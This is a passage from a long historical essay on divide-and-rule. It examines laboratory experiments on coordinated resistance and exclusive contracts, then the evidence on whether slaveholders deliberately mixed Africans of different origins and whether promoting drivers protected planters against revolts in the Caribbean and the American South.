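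Leaders often started taking from a beneficiary who resisted. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the leader took in at least six rounds. In nine of these games, only the beneficiary resisted the leader's first attempt to divide, and in eight of the nine the leader then switched to taking from that beneficiary. In 13 others, both responders resisted at first, and the leader did the same in 10. Resisting was probably less risky than these counts imply, since they exclude the games in which resistance worked. In 30 eight-round games, the leader tried to divide the responders but later left them alone for at least half of the rounds, including the last. The beneficiary had resisted in 26 of those.

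To test whether fear of becoming a target kept people from resisting, Cason and Mui ran six more sessions of the eight-round game without messages. They shuffled the responders' labels every round so the leader couldn't tell which of the two had resisted before. The responders could still keep track of each other because there were only two of them. Beneficiaries resisted 30.2 percent of the time, compared with 12.8 percent when the leader could identify them, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent.

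That is almost exactly the rate at which dividing people stops being profitable in a single round. A leader who divides gains 2 if he succeeds and loses 6 if he fails, so he should stop once more than a quarter of his attempts fail. Without messages or hidden identities, the average failure rate never came near a quarter. Taking from both responders is profitable only if fewer than half of the attempts fail, and in the first ten rounds responders defeated 69 percent of these attempts. Most leaders soon learned to divide and rule without being told to, and after those ten rounds about 95 percent of all taking was divisive.

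Messages helped even in groups that stayed together for all 50 rounds, where they raised joint resistance in the first round from 25 to 81 percent. They also made it less common for one responder to challenge alone (22 to 29 percent of cases, compared with 28 to 42 percent without messages). A partner's latest promise was a better predictor of whether people would resist than the partner's action in the previous round.

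### Free conversation and larger units

The responders in these games could send only a yes or a no. A later experiment, *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), let responders write whatever they liked, and successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent. At that rate, a leader who divides earns about 3.4 a round on average, less than the 6 he gets by leaving people alone. The chat also gave responders several chances to state their intentions, but this mattered less than being able to use their own words. Siyu Wang and Daniel Houser suggest that free-form messages can convey both what the sender plans to do and how strongly the sender wants the other person to go along.

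Rulers often deal with whole groups, and the model by Acemoglu and colleagues treats each group, such as miners or farmers, as a single person. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) replaced every player with a group that had to make decisions together. Group leaders used divide and rule as often as individual leaders had, group subordinates resisted as often as individual ones, and communication between subordinates again helped to deter leaders. These results give some support for treating a group as a single person, although a few students making a decision together are far easier to keep united than an occupation or an ethnic group.

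### Unequal offers when people can talk

Weingast's game fixes the size of the bribe, but experiments on exclusive contracts let the divider choose it. In *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009), a seller pays buyers to shut out a cheaper rival, as in Miklós-Thal and Shaffer's model. The experiment has only two buyers, and the rival can enter if both refuse to sign.

When the buyers couldn't communicate, unequal offers shut out the rival no more often than equal ones, because the buyers were already failing to coordinate. When they could communicate and the seller had to make equal offers, they did better at keeping the market open, and the seller had to be more generous. But if the seller could make unequal offers to buyers who could communicate, he used them to divide the buyers, and shut out the rival more often than a seller who had to treat both alike. This suggests that selective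 offers are most useful against people who can talk to each other, and that a ruler who already keeps his subordinates from communicating may not need them much.

In some sessions, a computer repeated offers that human sellers had made earlier, and the buyers knew this. They signed less often than buyers who received offers from a person. *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* (Landeo, 2015), a review of this research, suggests that a human seller may arouse feelings of fairness and a wish to return a favor. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2007), the working version of the original study, also found that secret offers made it harder to shut out the rival profitably, which fits Miklós-Thal and Shaffer's theory.

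Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, ran a similar experiment with 198 students in Copenhagen and added offers made to buyers one at a time. Each buyer got 500 points if both refused and 165 otherwise, plus any payment for signing. A payment above 335 therefore made signing the better choice whatever the other buyer did.

| How the seller made offers | Rival shut out | Seller's average profit |
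|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the same time | 53% | 143 |
| Unequal, at the same time | 59% | 166 |
| One after the other, first offer public | 81% | 214 |
| One after the other, first offer secret | 74% | 194 |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant, which agrees with Landeo and Spier's result for buyers who couldn't talk. Approaching buyers in turn did make a difference. In theory, the seller should also have had to pay almost nothing, because the first buyer knows that the seller can always pay the second to sign, and so should sign for nothing. In practice, first buyers nearly always refused offers of 35 or less, and sellers offered them more than 180 on average. When the first buyer refused and the seller offered the second more than 335, over a quarter of second buyers also refused, though signing would have left them better off.

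Sellers who followed the textbook method, offering one buyer more than 335 and the other almost nothing, earned 119 on average, while those who made other unequal offers earned 183. Sellers usually earned more by offering both buyers moderate sums, so that each worried the other would sign, than by paying one of them in full.

These experiments had only two buyers. Landeo also reviews Smith (2011), which tested a version with more buyers and equal offers. Sellers succeeded less often when they needed a larger share of the buyers to sign. This matches the arithmetic of the ten operators, where an owner facing a low threshold has to pay more people. The number of buyers by itself had no significant effect.

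### What small stakes leave out

Students in the 2012 experiment at Purdue typically earned 25 to 40 US dollars for about 50 rounds, and challenging the leader cost them roughly ten cents. The worst they risked was losing a few rounds. These experiments are still good evidence about causes, because the researchers could change one rule, such as whether the leader knew who had resisted, while keeping the rest of the game the same. The experiments also show that some people will give up a bribe to help a stranger, at least when it costs them little.

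These experiments don't show how often enslaved people, colonial soldiers or strikers would resist together. In Weingast's game, a victim gains 5 if the challenge succeeds and loses 1 by challenging alone, so a one in six chance of support is enough. If the loss were 10, the victim would need a two in three chance, and if it were 45, nine in ten. An enslaved person who joined a failed revolt could lose their life. A striker usually risks a job and some months of wages, which is less than that but still far more than the ten cents at risk in the laboratory.

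The games also leave out much of what makes a workforce hard to unite. Resistance succeeds only if both responders join, so neither can leave it to the other, and the leader can't replace them. They have no prior reason to distrust each other, and neither is an informer. But the responders are also strangers, whereas people on a plantation or in a mining town had families, congregations and old friendships, which could make them more willing to take risks for one another than the students were. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low for a real case, so the comparisons between treatments are more useful than the percentages themselves.

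Cason and Mui argue more broadly that rulers have reason to suppress even apolitical gatherings, where people can learn who would stand by them, and to make sure they can read their subordinates' messages. They mention China's rule that microblog users register under their real names, and legal disputes over whether American employees may use company email for union business. But a government or an employer could have other reasons for such policies, and a laboratory experiment can't show which reasons mattered.

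## Did planters deliberately mix Africans of different origins?

In the laboratory games, two people who could exchange a few words often defeated a leader who tried to divide them. According to a common account of plantation slavery, owners prevented this by deliberately mixing Africans who couldn't understand one another when they bought them. The account combines three separate claims: that slaveholders recommended mixing, that they practiced it, and that it prevented revolts. Planters who believed in mixing may have been unable to do it, and it may not have made those who did any safer.

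### Old advice and a modern forgery

The advice to mix slaves of different origins is much older than Atlantic slavery. In Plato's *Laws*, an Athenian visitor describes the trouble in states with many slaves who speak the same language. His main example is the Messenians, whom the Spartans held in bondage in Messenia and who often rebelled. The visitor knows of only two remedies. One is to avoid having slaves from the same country and, if possible, with the same language, because "in this way they will more easily be held in subjection". The other, which he discusses for much longer, is to treat slaves justly.

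Aristotle gave similar advice in the *Politics*. The best farm workers for his ideal city would be slaves "not all of the same race and not spirited", who would work well and not rebel. The Roman writer Varro, in *On Agriculture*, also told landowners not to buy too many slaves from one nation, but his reason was that this led to "domestic quarrels". If Varro was right, slaves from the same nation fought with each other, and mixing them with strangers made the estate more peaceful. His reasoning is almost the opposite of divide and rule, though it would have led an owner to buy the same mix of slaves as Plato's advice.

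Richard Ligon, an Englishman who lived in Barbados in the late 1640s, wondered why the enslaved Africans, who greatly outnumbered the Europeans, didn't kill their masters and take the island. In his history of Barbados (1657), he gave three reasons: the Africans had no weapons, they lived in terror, and they came from several parts of Africa and spoke different languages, so that "one of them understands not another". He didn't claim that the planters had chosen this mixture.

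William Smith, who surveyed West African forts for the Royal African Company in the 1720s, came closer to describing a policy. He advised slave traders on the Gambia River to buy people from the different nations on both banks. He wrote in a 1744 book that with some of every sort on board, a plot had no more chance of succeeding "than of finishing the Tower of Babel".

The text that people most often quote as proof of a planned policy, the "Willie Lynch letter", is a forgery. It purports to be a speech given in Virginia in 1712 by a West Indian slaveowner, who promises his listeners 300 years of control if they set their slaves against each other. Nobody has found any trace of it from before the late twentieth century, and it contains words, such as "refueling", that no speaker in 1712 could have used. It spread in the 1990s, helped by Louis Farrakhan, who quoted it at the Million Man March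 in Washington in 1995. Even if it were genuine, it would be weak evidence for deliberate mixing, because the supposed speaker wants to exploit differences such as age, sex and skin color but doesn't mention African origin.

### Crowds or clusters?

The anthropologists Sidney Mintz and Richard Price put forward the most influential version of the older view in the 1970s. They thought that captives reached the Americas as crowds of strangers with many languages and customs, and became communities only by creating new institutions together. In the 1990s the historian Philip Morgan also stressed how mixed most slave populations were. Neither argument requires that planters mixed Africans deliberately, since ships and sales could have scattered people anyway.

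Gwendolyn Midlo Hall (2005), in *The Clustering of African Ethnicities in the Americas*, disputes both the claim that Africans of the same origin were scattered and the claim that planters planned it. She calls the belief that masters always tried to separate new arrivals a "false truism", though she accepts that some did. In her view, generations of historians repeated a handful of remarks by observers. Many also relied on English-language records, which contain much less about Africans' origins than French, Spanish or Portuguese ones.

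Hall found a subtler mistake in how historians counted voyages. Suppose a port receives 1,000 captives from Senegambia in the 1720s, 1,000 from the Gold Coast in the 1730s and 1,000 from Angola in the 1740s. The thirty-year total looks like an even mixture of three regions, but a planter who bought all his workers in the 1730s would have had only people from the Gold Coast. Hall argues that captives did arrive in such waves. The longer they stayed on board, the more died, so captains filled their ships quickly, usually at one or two ports on a single coast, and took most of the captives to a single American port.

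Planters often bought several people from the same ship. Gabriel Debien, a historian Hall cites, studied two large sugar estates that bought new workers in groups of ten, twenty or thirty, each group from one nation. Hall found similar purchases in Louisiana. Of thirteen Mandingo captives who arrived from Jamaica in 1785, one buyer took six and another took five. Single buyers took all ten Mandingo captives from a ship in 1787, all ten Kongo captives from the same ship, and all nine Kongo captives from another ship in 1786.

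Hall's best evidence that buyers made deliberate choices concerns people from the Bight of Benin, the coast of modern Togo, Benin and western Nigeria. The last documented ship to bring captives directly from there to Louisiana arrived in 1728. Yet people from the Bight were heavily concentrated in parts of the colony between 1770 and 1803, when the colony got most of its captives through the Caribbean. Few of the ships reaching the Caribbean islands that supplied Louisiana came from the Bight in those years, so Hall concludes that traders must have picked these people out. But the records are thin, since only 136 of her 2,920 individual records of people shipped from the Caribbean in that period give a specific African origin.

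### What planters could choose

Hall thinks planters often chose particular groups for their skills. She points out that Senegambia and the neighboring coast, where people had long grown rice, accounted for 46 percent of recorded voyages to rice-growing parts of the Americas but only about 13 percent of all recorded voyages.

Eltis, Morgan and Richardson, in *Agency and Diaspora in Atlantic History*, broke the figures down by period and reached a different conclusion:

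| Share of arriving captives from the rice-growing coast | Before 1751 | 1751–1775 | 1776–1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina and Georgia | 22% | 58% | 51% |
| Caribbean | 10% | 24% | 14% |

South Carolina's planters established their rice industry before 1750, when only about a fifth of arriving Africans came from that coast. The share more than doubled after 1750, but it also more than doubled in the Caribbean, which exported no rice. Eltis and colleagues therefore put more weight on conditions in Africa, shipping routes and merchants' strategies than on what planters wanted. Their objection has some force against Hall in particular, because her rice figures pool voyages from different periods, a practice she criticizes in others.

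Virginia's planters had even less control. They said they preferred captives from the Gambia and the Gold Coast, but the York River, where the richest of them lived, received most of its captives from the Bight of Biafra, in what is now eastern Nigeria. British merchants used larger ships on that coast than in the Gambia, and they sent their largest ships to the markets where they could sell the most people quickly. Most wealthy planters bought only a few people from each ship, but they made these purchases within ten or fifteen years, while the same merchants were supplying the river. As a result, many of their estates had an unplanned concentration of people from one or two regions.

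Planters who could choose also had good reasons to keep countrymen together. A workforce whose members could not understand each other might have been safer for planters, but it was harder to train. Hall describes a Louisiana master who in 1730 suspected a new arrival of faking illness and sent a man from the same country to talk to him. Le Page du Pratz, who had managed the Company of the Indies' affairs in Louisiana, warned that newcomers from Guinea thought the French meant to kill them and drink their blood. He expected them to run away or kill themselves unless older slaves from their own nations reassured them. In Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, some planters preferred Igbo captives because those already there looked after the new ones.

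### Fifteen languages on one plantation

A planter who couldn't buy all his captives from one ship might end up with people of many origins. *African Cultures and Creolization on an Eighteenth-century St Kitts Sugar Plantation* reconstructs the workforce of Robert Cunyngham, a Scottish planter who, unusually, recorded the "country" of each African he owned. From 1729 to 1735, he owned at least 182 Africans, who between them had grown up speaking about 15 languages from five families. Some of these families are as far apart as the Romance and Slavic languages.

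The largest group, Akan speakers from the Gold Coast, had 43 members. Two of the 182 Africans picked at random would have had about a 12 percent chance of sharing a first language. Including pairs who could probably understand each other's languages without learning them, such as Ewe and Fon speakers, raises the chance only to about 13 percent.

Cunyngham bought few of these people from slave ships:

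| How Cunyngham acquired workers, 1728–1735 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing them from planters who owed him money | 167 | 65% |
| Renting them from neighbors | 39 | 15% |
| Buying them from slave ships | 35 | 14% |
| Buying them from other planters | 14 | 5% |

Buyers on St Kitts competed for every cargo. When the *King Solomon* arrived in 1721 with 296 captives, 57 colonists bought them, and most took only a few. Cunyngham found it easier to lend money to other planters and take their workers when they failed to pay. This brought him people whom others had gathered from many ships and islands, including 58 Creoles (people born in the Americas) from a single estate. Even captives sold under one coastal label didn't always share a language. One ship from the "Gold Coast" had collected captives along about a thousand miles of shore, and fewer than half of those Cunyngham bought from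 it spoke Akan.

The St Kitts study raises the possibility that Cunyngham also mixed people on purpose. In 1730 he placed 21 new arrivals with established slaves who were to teach them the plantation's routines, and only five got a teacher who spoke their language. A man named London, who spoke Bambara, went to live with a surgeon from Kongo, though seven men on the plantation spoke a language closely related to his. When Cunyngham divided his workforce between two sugar works in 1731, he spread the language groups fairly evenly between them.

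These facts are weaker evidence of a plan than they look. If Cunyngham had picked teachers at random from the other Africans in his records, he would probably have given only about two of the 21 newcomers a teacher who spoke their language. Five had one, so he wasn't systematically keeping countrymen apart. He mostly chose senior, skilled men as teachers, whatever their language. He made an exception for sugar boiling, where a small mistake could spoil the product, and put three Ewe-speaking newcomers with an Ewe-speaking boiler. The even division between the two works may simply reflect that each needed the full range of field hands and skilled workers. Perhaps he did want newcomers to give up their languages sooner, as the study suggests, but learning the plantation's common language would have made it easier for people of different origins to talk to each other.

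Planters also had financial reasons to buy from several ships. In 1754 and 1755, John Cope bought 25 Africans in four groups for Egypt, his sugar plantation in Jamaica. He probably split the purchases to spread the cost and to get healthy young adults, according to Radburn, in *[M]anaged at first as if they were beasts*. Radburn used the diaries of Thomas Thistlewood, the hired overseer who ran the plantation's daily work, to follow these people through "seasoning", the first few years, when planters forced newcomers to adapt to plantation life.

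Thistlewood assigned the first nine arrivals to established slaves, who were to feed them and teach them English. Planters worried that newcomers would end up working for their hosts under this system, so he fed the next group himself. He relied mainly on torture, rape and a few rewards to control the newcomers. Sixteen of the 25 ran away at least once. Mixing people of different origins can't stop them from running away alone. In 1755 the new Africans had had the least time to learn a common language, but they made up almost half of Egypt's runaways and only a quarter of its enslaved people.

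Shared hardship did not always create loyalty either. Morris, one of the 25, repeatedly ran away and was branded and chained for it. In 1759 he caught four other runaways within six months. When Derby, another of the 25, fled in December 1760, Philip, who had come to Jamaica on the same ship, brought him back.

### Revolts at sea

If language differences kept captives from rebelling, revolts should have been common on ships that carried people from a single region. Historians estimate that captives revolted on perhaps one voyage in ten, and the rebels rarely took control of the ship. The regional pattern of revolts also fits the theory poorly. Hall reports that revolts were 14 to 30 times more likely on ships trading in Senegambia or around Gabon than on ships from the Bight of Biafra or West Central Africa. Yet captives from West Central Africa were among those who could talk to each other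 most easily. The 21 West Central Africans Cunyngham owned all spoke Kongo languages, while his captives from the Gold Coast region spoke several unrelated ones.

Smith's advice to mix nations, however, concerned the Gambia, which lay on one of the most rebellious coasts. Captains may have mixed people there because they already feared a revolt, so the high rate of revolt doesn't prove that mixing was useless. But a common language was clearly not enough to cause a revolt.

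*Why Didn't Slaves Revolt More Often During the Middle Passage?* (Anthony Marcum and David Skarbek, 2014) explains why shipboard revolts were so rare by treating them as a collective action problem. If a revolt succeeded, all the captives could go free, including those who had taken no part, but the first to attack were the most likely to die. The crew had guns and kept the men in chains, so a few people acting alone had almost no chance. Even if the captives won, they still had to reach land in a ship that few of them knew how to sail. A common language would have helped them plan a revolt, but each captive would still have had reason to let others attack first.

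### Revolts on land

Rebels on land often shared an origin. In 1733, captives from Akwamu, a state inland from the Gold Coast, led a revolt on the Danish island of St. John. Eltis and colleagues note that they drew on their knowledge of how Akwamu had been governed. The rebels at Stono, South Carolina, in 1739 were probably from Kongo. They danced and made music as they gathered, and their tactics may also have come from home. South Carolina banned drums after the revolt.

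The largest of these revolts began in Jamaica in 1760. Most of the rebels were "Coromantees", the British name for people from the Gold Coast, many of whom spoke Akan. They killed about 60 white people before colonial troops defeated them with the help of the Maroons, free communities descended from runaways. More than 500 black people died in the fighting and the reprisals.

These cases don't show that plantations with one dominant group were more likely to rebel. About two thirds of the Africans who reached South Carolina in the 1730s came from West Central Africa, so most of the African rebels at Stono would probably have come from there even if origin had made no difference. In Jamaica, David Eltis, cited by Hall, estimates that people from the Gold Coast and the neighboring Slave Coast made up two thirds or more of the plantation workforce. A fair test would compare how often mixed and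 unmixed plantations rebelled, including the many that never did.

The evidence from Bahia, in northeastern Brazil, is better. In January 1835 about 600 Africans, many of them Muslims, fought soldiers and police in the streets of Salvador, the provincial capital. Most were Nagô, the Brazilian name for Yoruba speakers. The historian João José Reis found that the Nagô made up a far larger share of the people on trial than of the city's African population. Some Hausa Muslims joined them, but most other groups and almost everyone born in Brazil stayed out. Shared origin seems to have helped the rebels organize but made it harder to draw in other groups. It also didn't guarantee secrecy, since the authorities were warned through two freed African women, one of them a conspirator's partner.

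### Excluding the rebels, or keeping them apart

After another plot in 1765, Jamaica's assembly considered a bill to raise the import duty on Coromantees. Edward Long, a planter and historian who thought them exceptionally dangerous, supported the bill, but it failed. Many planters valued Coromantees as strong workers and wanted to keep buying them.

The planters had a collective action problem of their own. Each buyer got the whole benefit of a strong worker, while the added danger of a revolt fell on everyone in the colony. A duty would have made each buyer pay for some of the danger that his purchase created for the others.

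The Count of Arcos, who governed Bahia from 1810 to 1818, preferred to keep Africans of different origins separate. Slaveowners wanted him to ban the gatherings where Africans drummed and danced, especially after a Hausa revolt in 1814. Arcos thought the gatherings made the city safer because Africans met there by nation, which he believed renewed old hostilities between the nations each week. He argued that if the government stopped the gatherings, the nations might forget their quarrels and unite.

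Arcos's policy was nearly the reverse of Plato's. Plato wanted to break up groups of countrymen so that they couldn't plan together, while Arcos was willing to leave each group intact as long as it disliked the others. Suppose it takes four of the ten operators to stop the plant. If they belong to hostile groups of three, three, two and two, no group can stop it alone, but if they form two groups of five, either group can. Arcos's policy was therefore safe only while no nation was large enough to reach the threshold by itself, and he had little control over that because slave ships kept bringing more Nagô and Hausa to Bahia.

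### How strangers became a people

The groups that Arcos took to be ancient nations were partly new. "Coromantee" came from a trading post on the Gold Coast, and no single African people had called itself that. Cunyngham used "Mina" for people who spoke six languages from three families. Captives who had never thought of themselves as one people could become one in the Americas, where they had more in common with each other than with anyone else. A revolt that looks like the work of an old African nation may have depended on ties formed since capture.

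Newcomers to St Kitts also learned Creole, a language that grew out of contact between English and African speakers, from the people who housed and trained them. London, the Bambara speaker, and Poli, an Ewe speaker from the same ship, became masons together. They could not have understood each other in their native languages, but within about two years Cunyngham was sending them to work for other planters alongside white masons.

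They also married across regional and language divisions. Of the 49 marriages on the plantation that the study sorts by region, at most 14 were between people from the same broad region. Only four Akan-speaking women had Akan-speaking husbands, though Akan speakers were the largest language group.

Deaths slowed the change because planters bought new people to replace those who died. Cunyngham recorded 91 deaths and 28 births between 1729 and 1735. Still, by 1735 Creoles made up 43 percent of the people he owned and outnumbered the Akan speakers three to one. By 1743 they were probably the majority. A planter could keep his workforce divided by language only if he kept replacing it, and newcomers began learning from the others as soon as they arrived. Hawaii's sugar planters later mixed workers by nationality and faced a similar problem.

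In 1736, the authorities in Antigua, another Leeward island, claimed to have discovered a plot to blow up the leading colonists at a ball. They named Court, a Coromantee, and Tomboy, a Creole carpenter, as its leaders, and executed 88 people. Much of the evidence came from frightened witnesses, and historians disagree about how far the plot had gone, but the authorities clearly thought that Africans and Creoles could conspire together. In Saint-Domingue in 1791, Creoles, some of them drivers, joined Africans from many regions in a revolt that ended slavery in the colony within three years. Most of the rebels could speak to each other in the Creole language of the plantations.

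## Did raising some people above the rest protect planters?

A planter had limited control over where his workers came from, but he could decide which of them to promote. The owner of a big Caribbean sugar estate often lived in Britain and left his affairs to a local agent. The agent supervised the overseer, a hired manager who gave orders to enslaved drivers. The drivers ran the gangs of field workers, most of whom were women. Carpenters, coopers, masons, blacksmiths, sugar boilers and house servants worked outside the gangs.

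The historian Petley argues that even the most brutal slaveholders in Jamaica couldn't get steady work out of large groups for years by terror alone. The island had more than ten enslaved people for every free white person, and some estates had about 100. Managers therefore gave some workers better food, clothes and houses, and occasionally baptism in the planters' own church. Petley sees these rewards as a way to sow discord, like mixing people from different African nations. A manager of several Jamaican estates wrote in 1804 that mixing was general policy, meant to ensure "having two-thirds join the whites" in a revolt. Promoting some workers was another way to gain such allies.

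Varro had similarly advised Roman landowners to let their foremen own a little property and have children with a fellow slave, to make them steadier and more attached to the estate. He also thought owners should consult the best of the ordinary hands about the work, so that they would feel less despised. Varro doesn't mention that an owner could also threaten to sell a foreman's family.

### The driver's bargain

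English planters in the Caribbean developed the driving system in the seventeenth century, as their sugar estates grew. Henry Drax gave an early account of it in his 1679 instructions for his plantation in Barbados, which the historian Randy Browne discussed on the podcast Ben Franklin's World. Drax wanted his head driver to have extra fish or meat to share with his family and anyone else he liked, so the driver had favors of his own to give.

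In *The Driver's Story* (2024), Browne writes that in return, drivers had to call the roll at dawn and whip people who came late, worked too slowly or did the job badly, including pregnant women and mothers of newborns. By the early nineteenth century, Caribbean drivers recorded their gangs' work on wooden tally sticks, which white managers inspected at intervals. If the tally was short, the manager might have the driver flogged. Browne thinks perhaps a quarter of Caribbean drivers were women, many of them in charge of children's gangs, though planters often left these women out of their records.

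*The Man In The Middle*, an essay in American Heritage, describes drivers in the American South, who were themselves enslaved. They woke people with a horn, directed the plowing and picking, handed out rations and settled family quarrels. In return, a driver might get double rations, a better cabin, high boots and a greatcoat, and between ten and several hundred dollars a year. Some had their own plot of land and could make other slaves work on it. A driver's relatives usually got light work and escaped the whip. A driver could also punish a woman who refused him sex by giving her an impossible task and then whipping her for not finishing it.

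A driver could lose everything he had within a day. Owners sometimes whipped drivers in front of the people they commanded, or sent them back to the fields. Petley mentions a watchman in Barbados who lost his post, then killed his replacement and himself.

Drivers also had reason to fear the people below them. In Louisiana, one group of slaves murdered a driver by putting crushed glass in his food, and another group killed theirs and cut up the body to hide the crime. In Florida, a large group planned to escape from a driver named Prince. After the owner discovered the plan, several preferred jail to going back to work under Prince. Slaves could also complain to the owner, who didn't want a driver to cause so much anger that the work suffered.

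Many drivers therefore faked whippings to fool whites. Solomon Northup, a driver in Louisiana, learned to crack his whip within a hair's breadth of people without touching them. A Virginia driver called Gabe whipped a post while the man he was supposed to be whipping screamed, then sent him out of the barn with berry juice running down his back. The historian William Van Deburg, in *The Slave Drivers* (1979), used former slaves' accounts to argue against the older picture of drivers as brutes cut off from everyone else. But former slaves remembered some drivers with hatred, and one woman enjoyed the thought that hers was burning in hell.

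Drivers often kept important information from their masters. In August 1821, the drivers on a coffee plantation in Berbice, now part of Guyana, found the battered body of an enslaved woman named Madalon. They had some men hide it and told the manager that she had run away. The drivers feared for their own lives if the truth spread, and they trusted the more than 170 other people on the plantation to keep the secret (Browne 2011, *The "Bad Business" of Obeah*). If a ruler promotes people in order to learn about plots, those people may be the best able to hide the plots from him.

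### Letters to an absent master

Some drivers in the American South wrote regular reports to their owners. Starobin's *Privileged Bondsmen and the Process of Accommodation* uses these letters, and others by house servants, to study how privileged slaves saw their position.

William Pettigrew of North Carolina owned two plantations with about 40 slaves each. In the 1850s he left them for months at a time in the charge of two drivers, Moses and Henry, with no white overseer. He gave the drivers boots, while field hands got shoes, and kept reminding them that their good "credit" depended on how well the plantations ran. He also told them not to be unfriendly to each other, because a quarrel would hurt both places. Like the owner in Winter's example of the two foremen, he needed his intermediaries to work together. When Moses died, Pettigrew gave the job to Moses's cousin, whose father had also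 been a foreman.

The drivers reported that everyone was dutiful and longed to see their master. They also enforced his rules. In 1858 a patrol caught Dick Buck at night with flour and beat him. Moses whipped him again and locked him up. The worst trouble came from Frank Buck, a carpenter, who in 1857 made false keys, stole $160 in gold and silver, and ran away. He told white people on the road that his master had sent him to look for a runaway. After Frank was caught, Pettigrew canceled everyone's Christmas leave.

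Charles Colcock Jones, a Presbyterian minister in Georgia, relied on religion as well as presents. In 1851 his driver, Cato, wrote to him that he couldn't be faithful to God and unfaithful to his earthly master. In the same letter, Cato reported that a field hand named Cash had given up going to prayers and that Cash's wife, Phoebe, might cause trouble. Jones eventually sold the couple. Cash and Phoebe wrote to friends in Georgia in 1857, while waiting in New Orleans for a buyer, and asked them to tell Cato that the food the couple now threw away would feed his plantation for a season.

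Starobin thinks the letters point more to loyalty than to deception, though he warns that these drivers all worked for rich, absent owners and knew who would read what they wrote. Cato's later life is another reason for caution. After emancipation, according to American Heritage, he led a group of freed people who demanded land. Jones's widow Mary called him "a most insolent, indolent, and dishonest man". He may have been acting all along, or he may have meant what he wrote when he had no prospect of freedom. Either way, the Joneses couldn't tell from fourteen years of good reports what he would do once he had a choice.

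### Why planters distrusted overseers

Planters often trusted overseers less than drivers, even though overseers were free and usually white. American Heritage reports that overseers rarely lasted more than two or three seasons with one owner, while drivers stayed for years. James Hammond, a planter in South Carolina, often believed his driver over his overseer, and expected the driver to guard against the overseer's "excesses or omissions". House servants could also keep watch on the overseer. Hannah Valentine, who belonged to a governor of Virginia, sent her mistress a detailed report in 1838 on how hard the overseer worked and where he spent his evenings.

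According to *Race Relations in Slave Societies* (Lockley 2010), an overseer kept his post by delivering a crop, and few owners cared how he did it. Together, enslaved people therefore had some leverage over him, even when they had little over the owner. They could break tools, flood a rice field at the wrong time, or work so slowly that frost killed part of the sugar crop. An owner couldn't replace the whole workforce, but he could easily replace the overseer.

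Overseers also had their own interests. Some grew crops on their employer's land and paid the slaves to work there on Sundays. One in South Carolina hired twenty people at fifty cents each. An owner benefited somewhat when overseers and drivers competed for his favor, because each might report what the other hid, but the two could also make a private deal.

The law helped create the color line between the two jobs. *Divided Loyalties in a "Predatory War"* (2013), a study of overseers during the American Revolution, notes that seventeenth-century plantations in North America had black, white and Native American overseers. Legislators later reserved the job for white men, but planters didn't always comply. George Washington used black overseers, and Henry Laurens of South Carolina bought one for £600 in local currency.

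### When drivers led the revolt

Barbados had been an English colony for 189 years before it had a slave revolt. One planter recalled being so sure of his slaves' attachment that he slept with his chamber door open even on the night the revolt began, Easter Sunday 1816. *The Slave-Drivers' War* (Beckles 1985) names 22 of the main organizers and lists none of them as an ordinary field worker. Fourteen were drivers, and three others were a carpenter, a mason and a cooper. Nanny Grigg, the only woman on the list, was a house servant.

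Their work had given them much of what they needed to plan the revolt. Jackey, the head driver on the Simmons estate, called the meetings. His messenger, John, was a ranger. The National Archives, in *Bussa's rebellion*, explains that rangers looked after an estate's boundaries and dealt with its neighbors, so they had a reason to travel. It also describes Bussa, the African-born man the revolt is now named after, as a ranger, though Beckles calls him a driver. A few literate slaves and free men of color spread news from English papers about a bill to register slaves, which many people took for a plan to free them. The leaders completed their plans at a dance on Good Friday.

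The revolt broke out three days early, apparently because one of the rebels was drunk. The rebels burned a quarter of the year's sugar crop and did an estimated £175,000 of damage, but they had few guns. They killed one white militiaman and two black soldiers of a British regiment. The governor reported 144 executions by September, and an anonymous writer put the total of dead slaves at almost 1,000. Beckles estimates that about 3,900 enslaved men fought, though his own method gives closer to 3,600. He also had to guess what share took part.

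He also suggests that field workers may have held back because they resented the drivers or doubted their motives. John had threatened to burn the houses of people who didn't join. But the evidence for this explanation is thin. According to a militia colonel, everybody on one estate joined. On another, people watched the fighting without taking part and then refused to work the next day. Many may have stayed out because the revolt began before they were ready, or because they saw that the militia had muskets.

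The pattern was similar in the two large revolts that followed. More than ten thousand people took part in the 1823 revolt in Demerara, now part of Guyana, according to Momodu's *Demerara Rebellion of 1823* (2017). The leaders were Jack Gladstone, a cooper, and his father Quamina, a carpenter and the senior deacon of a mission chapel. As a cooper, Jack didn't work under a driver and could move around freely (Military Wiki, *Demerara rebellion of 1823*). He started the revolt by ringing the big bell at the center of the plantation (Harding, *The Demerara Uprising*). The rebels locked many whites in the stocks but killed very few.

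The largest revolt began in Jamaica just after Christmas 1831. Its leader, Samuel Sharpe, was a literate house servant and Baptist deacon in Montego Bay. He planned a strike in which enslaved people would refuse to return to work after the holiday, when the cane was ready to cut, unless their owners paid them wages. Sharpe's lieutenants included headmen and craftsmen from many estates, who swore in their own people. The strike turned into a war after rebels set fire to an estate on 27 December.

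| | Barbados, 1816 | Demerara, 1823 | Jamaica, 1831–32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people who took part | About 3,600–3,900 fighters | More than 10,000 | Perhaps 60,000 |
| Positions of known leaders | Mostly drivers, with some craftsmen | Cooper, carpenter and deacon | House servant and deacon, headmen, craftsmen |
| White people killed | 1 | 2 or 3 | 14 |
| Rebels killed or executed | About 200 to almost 1,000 | About 200 | More than 500 |

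Starobin thought that craftsmen and preachers, who were more independent than drivers, supplied most leaders of resistance in the American South. His examples are Gabriel, a blacksmith who planned a revolt in Virginia in 1800; Denmark Vesey, a free carpenter in Charleston; and Nat Turner, a preacher. Barbados fits this pattern less well. Whatever their trade, most of these leaders could travel or had regular reasons to meet people from other plantations.

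Most revolt leaders held some rank, but this doesn't show that promoting people was a mistake for the planters, because very few people of rank led revolts. Barbados had several hundred plantations and about 77,500 slaves in 1817, so the 14 drivers on Beckles's list were a small minority of the island's drivers. The list also rests largely on confessions to the planters' own investigators, who were looking for ringleaders and may have expected to find them among the drivers.

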